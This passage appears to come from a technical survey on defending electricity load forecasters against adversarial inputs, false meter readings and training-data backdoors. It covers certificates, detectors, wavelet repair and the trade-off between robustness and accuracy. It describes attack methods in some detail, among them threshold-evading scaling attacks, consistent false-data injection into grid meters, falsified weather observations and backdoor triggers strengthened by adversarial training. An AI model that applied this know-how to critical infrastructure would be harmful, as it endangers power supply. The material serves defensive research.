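| Traffic | 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic | 1 | 0.243 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| Traffic | 5 | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.188 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity | 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity | 5 | 0.914 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
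| Electricity | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Adversarial training was clearly the best defence when the attacker altered many series. But when the attacker altered only one electricity series, all three defences did worse than no defence. Smoothing added little benefit beyond that of noise in training.

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) found similar results in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* for forecasters that read one series at a time. On four datasets, adding noise during training greatly improved forecasts under attack and tended to improve ordinary forecasts too. Smoothing helped mostly against larger changes and could make forecasts slightly worse under small ones. They also tested a single false reading at the end of the history, between a tenth and ten times the true value, which is closer to what a hijacked meter might send. Adding noise only to the newest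 values often kept forecasts steadier when that reading was far from the true value.

### Why the median suits a forecast

Of these defences, only smoothing comes with a certificate, and early certificates for forecasters were weak. The one from Yoon and colleagues holds only for vanishingly small changes. Liu, Park and colleagues proved a bound for changes of any size. If $G(r)$ is the smoothed forecaster's probability that the loads will be at most $r$, and $G_\delta(r)$ is the same probability after the attack, then for $d$ series and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

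$$|G(r)-G_\delta(r)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

With ten series and noise of 50 megawatts, a change with a norm of 5 megawatts can move any such probability by at most 32 percentage points. At 16 megawatts the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, the most any probability can move, so it provides no guarantee.

The mean is the obvious way to combine the noisy forecasts into a single number, but it gives poor certificates, as Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Detection as Regression*. The proof uses only the mean and the range of possible forecasts, so it must allow for some of the noisy copies' forecasts jumping to the far end of that range. Suppose forecasts can range from 0 to 1,000 megawatts, the mean is 500, and the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget is half the standard deviation of the noise. The certified interval runs from about 310 to 690 megawatts, even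 if every noisy copy gave a forecast close to 500.

The median avoids this problem because a few extreme forecasts hardly move it. Whether a forecast is at most 505 megawatts is a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing theorem for classifiers limits how far an attacker can change the share of copies for which the answer is yes. Applying this to every possible threshold gives

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \;\le\; h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p}=\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma), \quad \overline{p}=\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma),$$

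where $h_p(x)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy forecasts fall, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of $z$.

Suppose the utility adds noise of 50 megawatts and wants to cover changes with a norm of up to 25, such as one reading off by 25 megawatts or all 24 off by about 5. The certified interval runs from the 31st to the 69th percentile of the noisy forecasts. If these forecasts follow a bell curve centred on 500 megawatts with a standard deviation of 10, the interval is 495 to 505 megawatts. With 1,000 noisy copies, the utility would sort the forecasts and take roughly the 260th and 740th values to allow for sampling error, which widens the interval by about a megawatt at each end.

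The guarantee also works in reverse. If the readings the utility received differ from the true ones by no more than the budget, the median forecast from the true readings would lie in the same interval. A utility that starts another power station only when the forecast exceeds 510 megawatts then knows that no attack within the budget has changed its decision. For a budget of 100 megawatts, however, the interval widens to 480–520 megawatts and depends on the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which take many more copies to estimate well.

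Chiang and colleagues used the median to certify the boxes an object detector draws around things in a photograph, but the theorem applies to any numerical output. For a forecast of many hours, the utility can compute an interval for each hour. *Center Smoothing* (2021) instead certifies the whole list of outputs at once, by finding a ball that still contains at least half of the noisy outputs after an attack. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) goes back to using the mean but adds further statistics, such as the variance of the noisy forecasts. In the example above, a standard deviation of 10 is much more informative than a possible range of 0 to 1,000.

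### Attacks that stay below the alarm

Real attackers are probably less concerned with staying within a norm budget than with avoiding detection. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (April 2026), Anand and Pappas studied an attacker who may change the readings in any way that doesn't set off a detector. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state space model, which summarises past readings in a short list of numbers called the state, updates the state with each new reading, and runs it forward to produce forecasts.

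They analysed a simplified version in which every step is linear. The forecasts are then $y = Hu$, where $u$ is the history and $H$ is a fixed matrix, and a change $\delta$ in the history moves the forecasts by $H\delta$. For changes with a norm of at most 1,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le 1} \|H\delta\|_2 = \sigma_{\max}(H),$$

the largest singular value of $H$, which is the most that $H$ can stretch any input.

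The analysis also shows which parts of the model make it vulnerable. Suppose the state is a single number that the model multiplies by 1.05 every hour. A false reading from 84 hours ago then has about 60 times its original effect ($1.05^{84}$), whereas a multiplier of 0.95 would shrink the effect to about a hundredth. If the stage that runs the state forward has a multiplier above 1, errors grow in the same way with the length of the forecast. In small experiments on a noisy sine wave, the damage rose with the length of both the history and the forecast.

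They then tested the full model on one customer's electricity use, predicting 12 hours from the previous 84. They retrained it on attacks that stayed just below the threshold of one of two detectors.

- The first compares readings with earlier forecasts of them, and its threshold allowed two or three false alarms a year. Without an attack the retrained forecaster's MAE was 46 kilowatts, and under attack it was 108.
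- The second is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the readings, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. It gave four or five false alarms a month. The MAE was again 46 without an attack but 225 under attack.

The utility should prefer the first detector, because it pays for the total forecast error, which was twice as large with the second. The second detector let through much larger input changes, which caused the larger error, and it also gave more false alarms. Anand and Pappas prefer it because the error per unit of input change was lower (0.35 against 0.46). On three other datasets, retraining with the second detector lowered the error under attack by 3% to 16%, though on two of them the error without an attack fell by about as much or more.

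An attacker can manipulate a forecast without using the forecasting model. The attacker scales the whole history up or down by a factor calculated to keep the error just below the alarm threshold, which requires only that threshold and a good estimate of the coming loads. This attack did at least 33% more damage than PGD with a small step size, though that is a weak form of PGD.

### Comparing forecasts from shortened copies

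Some newer forecasters are large models pretrained on many kinds of time series or adapted from language models. They accept histories of any length. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to detect false readings without access to the model's parameters.

1. Split the incoming history into shorter ones, for example the odd-numbered and the even-numbered readings.
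2. Run the forecaster on each.
3. Measure how well the forecasts correlate, and raise an alarm if the correlation is below a threshold. The threshold comes from clean data alone.

If an attacker tunes the false readings to the full history, their effect should change when half of them are missing. Forecasts from genuine readings should stay much the same.

Ma and colleagues tested the detector on data for the oil temperature of electricity transformers in China and for electricity use in northern Illinois and in Romania. In the main attack, the attacker could query the forecaster but had no access to its inner workings.

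| Forecaster | Clean histories wrongly flagged | Attacked histories missed |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–5.2% | 0–7.3% |
| TimeLLM | 1.0–7.2% | 0.9–8.7% |
| TimesFM | 0–3.9% | 0–1.9% |

The ranges cover the three datasets and, for TimeGPT, three lengths of shortened copy. The test sets were small, with as few as 66 clean histories, so one mistake could shift a rate by 1.5 points. On the Illinois data with TimesFM, the detector also caught 99% of white-box PGD attacks, with false alarms on 3.9% of clean histories. At that rate, a utility that forecasts every hour would get nearly one false alarm a day for each series.

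In the white-box attacks, the attacker knew the forecaster but didn't try to fool the detector. Ma and colleagues describe another attack as adaptive because it alters only 40% of the time steps, and the detector caught it 99% of the time too. A stronger test would search for false readings that mislead the forecaster on the full history and on both halves at once. Ma and colleagues argue that the attacker can't predict how the defender will shorten the history, but the defender's choice stays fixed once made, and an attacker could also optimise over many possible choices.

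Some attacks don't need such a search. If a meter reports every value 10% too low, the odd and even readings are too low by the same proportion. Both halves then give similar forecasts, about 10% too low, so the detector finds that they agree.

### Detecting and repairing within 16 milliseconds

The utility still needs a forecast after an alarm, so Shi and colleagues' system tries to repair the suspicious readings. It works at a local control centre, where an industry standard allows 16 milliseconds to deliver a control message.

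Six specialist detectors each examine a different kind of evidence:

- the date and time;
- statistics of the forecast, such as its peak and trend;
- the same statistics for an internal forecast, in which the forecaster predicts the later part of the history from the earlier part;
- the difference in complexity and distribution between the internal forecast and the readings it was meant to predict;
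- the errors of the internal forecast;
- a suspicion score from the forecasting model itself, recomputed after smoothing or splitting the history if the first score is high.

The defender can check the internal forecast immediately because the readings it predicts have already arrived. Each specialist outputs its confidence that the history is false, and a small neural network, the coordinator, decides whether to accept or reject the history. All seven train together by reinforcement learning, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and wasted time.

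If the coordinator rejects the history, a wavelet transform separates it into a slow trend and four levels of finer detail. In the simplest kind of wavelet, a pair of readings such as 500 and 508 becomes an average of 504 and a detail of 4. Repair shrinks the details and leaves the average unchanged. Shrinking the detail by 3 reduces it to 1, so the repaired readings are 503 and 505.

The system finds the most similar window in the same customer's clean history and shrinks each level by the amount that brings the repaired window closest to it. It uses the old window only to set these amounts, never to replace live data. If no old window is similar enough, the system skips the repair and makes a persistence forecast, which assumes the load will stay as it was.

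Shi and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of alarms that are real and $R$ the share of attacks caught. Their best version scored above 0.91 for both attacks on all three energy datasets. That depended on the right combination of forecaster and training algorithm. With the same forecaster and another algorithm, the score on one dataset fell from 0.99 to 0.78. Reinforcement learning itself added little. In a comparison of ways to combine the evidence, the best version scored 0.965 and an ordinary supervised network 0.951. The tests also used equal numbers of clean and attacked histories, so with rarer attacks a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

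Repair cut the error in the input by 35% to 83%, but the repaired readings were still far from the true ones. Their relative error stayed above 1.5 in all six tests, while replacing the whole window with its true average would give an error of 1. Repair still brought the forecasts closer to the clean forecast, reducing their deviation from it by 39% to 89% with TimeLLM but only by 9% to 45% with TimesFM.

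Detection and repair together took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. Both times are within the 16-millisecond limit, but the limit also includes sending the message, which leaves only 1.5 milliseconds for that in the worst case.

The attacker in these tests could query the forecaster and knew how the defence worked, but not its calibrated parameters. Both attacks were existing methods that didn't target the detectors, and the detectors had been trained on examples of each. Carlini and colleagues would accept secret parameters only if querying the system can't reveal them. An attacker who can see which histories the utility rejects might work out many of them. Wavelet repair is designed to leave slow changes in place, so if a meter read 40 megawatts too high for a week, nearly all of the error would remain.

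### When false readings agree with one another

Power companies can also check meter readings against the physics of the grid. Suppose a substation feeds two metered lines that carry 200 and 300 megawatts, and a third meter measures the total, 500. If an attacker raises the first line's reading to 240, the line readings add up to 540 and no longer match the total. If the attacker also raises the total to 540, the readings match again and the check misses the change.

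The same is true of larger networks. If the readings are $z = Mx$, where $x$ lists the true flows and $M$ describes how the network connects them to the meters, a consistency check asks whether any set of flows could have produced the readings. An attacker who adds $Mc$, for any list of changes $c$, produces

$$z + Mc = M(x+c),$$

which are exactly the readings an honest grid would give if its flows were $x+c$. No check that uses only these readings can tell the two apart, however sensitive it is. The attacker needs to know how the network is connected and to control every meter that $Mc$ changes.

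Protected meters, which the attacker can't alter, perhaps because they are sealed and send their data over a separate channel, make this harder. If only the total is protected, the attacker can still report 240 and 260 on the two lines, which keeps the total load correct but makes the division between the lines wrong. If any two of the three meters are protected, no change to the third can pass the check. In general, the defender needs enough protected meters to determine all the flows from those meters alone, which can be far fewer than all the meters in the grid.

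Real meters have small errors, so the check must tolerate small mismatches, and an attacker can hide false changes of that size. Protecting a meter from tampering also doesn't prevent faults. But even one protected meter measuring the total load would let the utility forecast that load from data the attacker can't reach.

### Attack or heatwave?

A heatwave raises the load at many substations at once, and the readings agree because they are true. A large, consistent attack can look the same from the meters alone. A defence that mistakes the heatwave for an attack may smooth away the rise that the forecaster needs to see.

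Shi and colleagues tested their repair under unusual conditions. In the table, harm is the share of repaired histories whose forecast error rose by more than 1%.

| Conditions | Cut in input error | Harm | Rejected histories repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same season as the clean history | 61.8% | 2.1% | 94.2% |
| Different season | 42.8% | 8.4% | 72.6% |
| Rare events | 29.4% | 9.7% | 55.1% |

Repair works worst in rare events because the clean history contains few windows like them. In nearly half of those cases, the system abandons the repair and forecasts no change in load. If the load is climbing by 20 megawatts an hour, that forecast is 60 megawatts too low after three hours.

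To tell the two apart, the utility needs evidence from outside the suspect meters. A real heatwave should also appear in readings from thermometers, neighbouring utilities and any protected meters. Device logs may contain traces of a break-in. In a separate test on simulated grid data, Shi and colleagues had an AI agent search such logs. It found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alerts in 30 days.

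Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, falsified measurements given to GenCast, a Google model that predicts the world's weather from its two most recent states. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's parameters, which is realistic because developers usually publish such models. They required the changes to average zero for each variable and stay within the normal noise of the measurements. By altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, fewer than a single polar-orbiting satellite supplies, they produced forecasts of heatwaves, hurricanes and heavy rain that never happened. They could also hide real events, and made the forecast show Hurricane Katrina missing New Orleans.

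Even under theoretically ideal conditions, detection succeeded less than 3.1% of the time. Imgrund and colleagues altered the combined global grid that GenCast reads rather than the raw satellite data. A real attacker would have to get the changes through the step they skipped, in which weather services merge data from many sources.

A false heatwave of this kind would reach the utility through the weather forecast, while all its own meters were reading correctly. Comparing the forecast with local thermometers would expose the error only once the heat failed to arrive. A second forecast from a conventional physics-based model might expose it earlier, because the attacker tuned the changes to GenCast. The changes could still affect that forecast, though, if both models start from the same satellite data.

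## Can one defence cover both training and prediction?

A forecaster can pass one test with a poisoned archive and another with false live readings, and still fail when an attacker supplies both. In this joint attack, the attacker turns the clean archive $D$ into $D'$ by altering up to $r$ records, and also changes the input by $\delta$. The worst loss is

$$\max_{D' \in B_r(D),\; \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta(D')}(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

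where $B_r(D)$ is the set of all archives within the poisoning budget.

A backdoor attack manipulates both training and prediction, because it needs both the poison and the trigger. Separate certificates for training and prediction can both fail to cover it, because neither applies to a poisoned model that receives a changed input. The training certificate proves only that poison can't change the answer to the original input, and the prediction certificate proves only that the clean model keeps its answer when the input changes.

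### The same false reading, twice

A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the live data. This can be a serious obstacle when a company trains an image classifier once and doesn't retrain it. It's a much smaller obstacle when a utility retrains its forecaster every month on its own meter readings, because anyone who controls a live meter also supplies part of the next month's training data.

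Suppose a hijacked meter reports a zigzag and then several hours of loads well below the true ones. If the utility makes a forecast every hour, each false reading distorts up to 24 forecasts straight away and enters 48 training windows at the next retraining. An attacker who repeats the sequence often enough plants the backdoor without direct access to the archive.

The utility also has to decide what to store when a live defence repairs a reading. Archiving the raw value puts a false reading into future training data, while archiving the repaired value puts in any mistakes the repair made. For example, if the defence smoothed away the start of a real heatwave, the next forecaster would learn that heatwaves start more gradually than they do. It seems safer to keep both values with a record of the alarm, and to leave the flagged hours out of training until somebody has checked them.

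### Does adversarial training resist poison?

Published results conflict on whether adversarial training also stops backdoors, largely because they concern different kinds of poison. Adversarial training might stop backdoors because its min-max method trains a model to give the same output when the input changes, and a backdoor's trigger is a change to the input.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses ordinary adversarial training against poison that lowers a model's accuracy in general. This can work if the attacker changes the training inputs only slightly and leaves the labels alone. Suppose the true reading is 500 megawatts and the attacker, who may change it by up to 4, records 496. Adversarial training with the same budget covers every value from 492 to 500, which includes the true one. If $\tilde x$ is the altered input and $x$ the true one, then

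$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x+\delta),\,y\big) \;\ge\; L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big),$$

so a model with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned data also has a low loss on the true data. This holds even if the attacker has altered every record, which would defeat a filter. But it requires correct labels, and a forecaster's targets come from the same series as its inputs, so false readings end up in the answers as well.

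Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to poisoning in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. For each batch of training images, their defence does the following.

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images to use as targets.
2. Pick a wrong label for the targets, and slightly alter the first group in a way that would push the model towards that label. Five steps of a known poisoning attack are enough.
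3. Train on both groups with their correct labels.

The defence reportedly withstood adaptive attacks and reduced accuracy less than differentially private training or ordinary adversarial training did. It needs no trusted data, but the defender has to choose a perturbation budget in advance. Because it trains on poisoned data instead of evasion attacks, its success isn't evidence that ordinary adversarial training resists poisoning.

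In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training can make backdoors much more effective. They put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's chosen class, so every label stayed correct.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
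| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Similarly, training a network to have tight interval bounds raised the backdoor's success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%. A network trained for input certificates can therefore be easier to poison.

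The likely cause is that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to changing each pixel's brightness by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network may recognise a class partly by faint regularities, perhaps 0.02 in size. An attacker can reverse these within the limit, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore them. The attacks used in training barely alter a sticker that changes pixels by close to 1, and the sticker always appears with the same label, so the network relies on it more. The paper's meta-review from the NeurIPS conference favoured this narrower explanation over a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

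### Which triggers survive

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the effect of adversarial training on a backdoor depends on the trigger and on the perturbations used in training. With a small patch as the trigger, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made the backdoor stronger as the perturbation budget rose, and at 12/255 the backdoor worked every time. At 16/255 its success rate fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on clean data was down to about 70%.

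Spatial adversarial training worked much better against patches. It trains the model on images in which an attack has moved pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Moving the pixels probably distorts the patch. Clean accuracy was 84.2%, and the backdoor worked 3.0% of the time. Moving pixels at random reduced accuracy by about as much, but the backdoor still worked 45.0% of the time.

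For a faint picture blended into the whole image, the ranking was reversed. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of just 4/255 cut the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, while spatial training did not work well.

A defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao, Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average success rate of seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, one whole-image trigger still worked 22.9% of the time. The $\ell_\infty$ part of the training used a budget of 2/255, a quarter of what evasion tests usually use, so the low backdoor rates don't show that the models would resist standard evasion attacks.

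*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies up to 2024 as finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks can increase vulnerability to backdoors. The detailed results discussed here are all for images. If they carry over to forecasting, training against changes of 4 megawatts per reading would do little to stop a 40-megawatt zigzag and might make it more effective.

### Proofs for a poisoned model and a changed input

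Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, extended randomised smoothing to backdoors. They add bell-curve noise to every training image, train a model on the result, and repeat this with fresh noise until they have 1,000 models for CIFAR-10. Each model also adds its own fixed noise to the test image, because models trained on noisy images do badly on clean ones. The models then vote. If $r$ training images contain the same trigger $\delta$, the certificate holds as long as

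$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{r}}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading answers and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the limit is $0.256/\sqrt{r}$. A trigger with a norm of 0.1 is then covered in up to six training images. A trigger that turns one pixel from black to white has a norm of at least 1, and isn't covered even in one.

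The certificate proves that an image with the trigger gets the same answer as it would if the training images had contained no triggers. That answer can still be wrong, because the trigger might fool even a clean model. The proof also doesn't cover changed labels. For triggers with a norm of 0.1, Weber and colleagues certified correct answers for about 24% of the CIFAR-10 images on which the backdoor had fooled an ordinary model. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they certified 9% to 16%.

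The method of Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, gives the stronger guarantee that a joint attack can't change the answer the system would give to the clean input after clean training. The attacker may alter up to $r$ training records and the input, changing at most $s$ values in each. The system randomises both:

1. Draw $k$ training records at random, allowing repeats.
2. With a fixed probability, replace each value in those records with a random other value. Do the same to the input, and to the labels if the attacker may change them.
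3. Train a model on the altered records and use it to classify the altered input.
4. Repeat with fresh draws and take a vote. The experiments used 1,000 models.

Drawing few records for each model leaves many models with no poisoned records. With 100 records per model and 0.5% of the archive poisoned, $0.995^{100} \approx 61\%$ of the models train only on clean records. At 1% this falls to 37%, so drawing alone can't guarantee a majority of clean models. The random replacements help because a genuine record and its poisoned version often look alike once both are noisy. In a test on MNIST, the attacker changed one pixel in each poisoned image and did not alter the input at prediction time. At 1% poison, drawing alone certified none of the test images, and adding the random replacements raised this to 46%.

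Certificates for the joint attack are smaller. On a task with two of the CIFAR-10 classes, clean accuracy was 71.7%. When the attacker could change one value in the input but no training images, 41.0% of answers were still correct and certified. This fell to 29.2% when the attacker could also change one value in each of 0.2% of the training images. Telling handwritten zeros from ones was much easier, and 91.9% of answers were still correct and certified with 3% of the training images poisoned. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset and the malware dataset EMBER, the certified radius was almost zero.

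### A vote among certified models

A defender could also combine partition voting, as in DPA, with input certificates. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the utility splits its archive into 100 parts and trains a model on each. Every model has a deterministic input certificate, for example because it is a Lipschitz network. For today's input, 90 models vote "normal", and 80 of those votes are certified against any change within the attacker's input budget.

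In the worst case, the other 20 models all vote for the same rival after the input changes. The score is then 80 to 20, and each corrupted part can move one vote to the rival. After 29 corrupted parts the score is 51 to 49, and a thirtieth would make it a tie. The answer is therefore safe from 29 corrupted parts combined with any input change within the radius. If the attacker can't change the input, all 90 votes count, and the answer is safe from 39 corrupted parts.

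With $c$ certified votes among $k$ models, the system tolerates the largest whole number of corrupted parts below $c - k/2$. If 55 of 100 votes are certified, that number is 4. Splitting the data reduces the number of certified votes, because models trained on little data tend to have small margins and therefore small input certificates. The bound is conservative, because a real attacker would have to find one input change that fools all the uncertified models at once.

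Deterministic certificates are simpler to combine than those from sampling. If each of 80 smoothing certificates had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 8%, so the defender would need a stricter limit on the chance of error for each model.

Abstract Gradient Training offers a way to cover attacks on both training and prediction with one model. The defender passes a range of possible inputs through the network together with the range of possible parameters. Suppose a forecast is a reading of 500 megawatts times a weight, and poisoned training data could put the weight anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05. The forecast then lies between 475 and 525 megawatts. If the attacker can also move the reading by up to 10 megawatts in either direction, it lies between 465.5 and 535.5. Sosnin and colleagues point out that such certificates assume the attacker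 can't influence the order of the training data, the starting parameters or the training settings.

### When the attacker watches the model learn

The poisoning certificates described so far assume that the attacker chooses all the poison before training starts. But if a utility keeps updating its forecaster, an attacker can watch the forecasts change and adjust the next false reading. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate for this situation. The model updates after every new record, and each record has a fixed probability of being false. The attacker sees the model's current parameters $\theta$ and chooses the false record $z$ from a permitted set.

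The certificate limits the attacker's average gain over a long run. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, that average is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\Big),$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the parameters after the next update and $\ell$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise. Once the system has settled into a steady pattern, $\lambda$ is as large on average after an update as before it, so the two $\lambda$ terms cancel. What remains is the average loss, which can't exceed the maximum. The defender looks for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound.

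Suppose a model estimates a constant load of 500 megawatts by moving a tenth of the way towards each new reading. An attacker controls one reading in 20 and can shift it by up to 40 megawatts. If the attacker always reports 540, the average squared error is 8. Choosing $\lambda(\theta) = 7.5\,(\theta-500)^2$ proves that no attacker, however adaptive, can push the average squared error above about 10.3, which means a root-mean-square error of at most about 3.2 megawatts.

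Bose and colleagues worked out the bound for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested it on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the records corrupted, and on a linear model that scores how helpful a chatbot's answers are. None of the attacks they tried exceeded the certified bound.

A utility would have trouble meeting the certificate's assumptions. The clean data must keep the same distribution, but electricity use changes with the seasons. False records must also arrive at random, whereas a hijacked meter may send only false records for weeks. The certificate bounds a long-run average, so one forecast could still be badly wrong. It does not cover neural networks or false inputs at prediction time.

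### One joint defence or several layers?

A joint certificate rules out every coordinated attack within its budget, but the budgets certified so far are too small for most practical uses. Separate layers are more flexible, because the utility can check the archive, train a robust forecaster and screen live readings, then replace any one defence when somebody breaks it. As with two detectors, though, a second layer helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses.

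Layers of defence can fail together when they learn from the same data. A live detector that learns what is normal from a poisoned archive may treat the trigger as normal. Layers can also fail together when they share an assumption. If every meter reads 10% low, checks for disagreement between meters will miss the error in both the archive and the live feed. A protected meter would then help more than a third check of the same type.

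One defence can also affect how well another works. Weng and colleagues tested two filters, including spectral signatures, on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison. With ordinary training and mislabelled poison, one filter found 82% of the poison and the other found 100%. With adversarial training and correctly labelled poison, each found about half. But a repair method, which reconstructs the trigger from the finished model and trains the model to ignore it, worked better after adversarial training. It reduced the success rate of a complex trigger to 1.2%, compared with 39.3% after ordinary training. The kind of poison also differed in both comparisons, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. Still, a defender who uses adversarial training has some reason to add a repair step afterwards rather than rely on a filter alone.

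*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists other interactions between attacks. Poisoning can make it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and a backdoor can make a model harder to copy.

Testing each layer separately would miss these effects, so the utility's engineers should test the whole system. They should poison the raw archive, run every filter, train the forecaster, and then attack the live readings with full knowledge of every layer. They should also let the system store those readings and retrain on them, then attack it again, because some of the damage may appear only after the next retraining.

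## What does protection cost?

Defences have drawbacks all the time, even if attacks are rare. The most disputed is lower accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarially trained networks usually misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks do, and researchers disagree about whether this is inevitable.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial task in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

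A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so the average's expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature that much against the label. This moves the weak features' average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

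A cleverer classifier can't escape the conflict. When the strong and weak features disagree, it has to trust one or the other. On clean inputs they disagree about 5% of the time, and the weak features are nearly always right. Under attack they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell which case it faces, because the shifted weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Each point of clean accuracy it gives up can therefore gain at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy:

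$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big)$$

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on a classification task they constructed, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19% accuracy on adversarially perturbed ones, even with unlimited training data.

The example shows that a trade-off can come from the data, in which case no training method can remove it. It doesn't show that this happens with photographs or meter readings. On real images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, and lowered it when there were many.

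### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some brightness value, while the usual attack budget is 0.031. After excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, they found that the smallest difference between images from different classes was at least three times the budget in all four datasets they examined.

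With gaps this large, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by picking the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. If the classes are 0.212 apart and the attacker moves an image by 0.031, the image is still within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class. In the artificial task, by contrast, the classes overlap because the noise has no limit.

This proves that a good classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every possible image of every class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier can exist even when no one can learn it from the available data. Images that nobody has collected may also be closer together than the collected ones.

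Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for much of the lost accuracy. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. They tried adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network reached 96.7% on clean images, so dropout recovered about half the lost clean accuracy.

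Morris, Murray and Stinson proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (October 2026) that the two aims nearly coincide for small budgets if the classifier can take any form. The boundary between two classes moves in proportion to the budget $\varepsilon$ if the best ordinary boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners. The theorem assumes that the data vary continuously, so it does not cover the artificial task, whose strong feature takes only two values.

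For finite datasets, the theorem requires a number of records that grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 24 readings and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $10^{36}$ records, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore gives a utility no practical assurance that it can have both.

### Does robust learning need more data?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one training record is enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robust accuracy. Suppose each input has 10,000 features. One class is centred on a hidden list of 1s and −1s, and the other on the same list with the signs reversed. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5.

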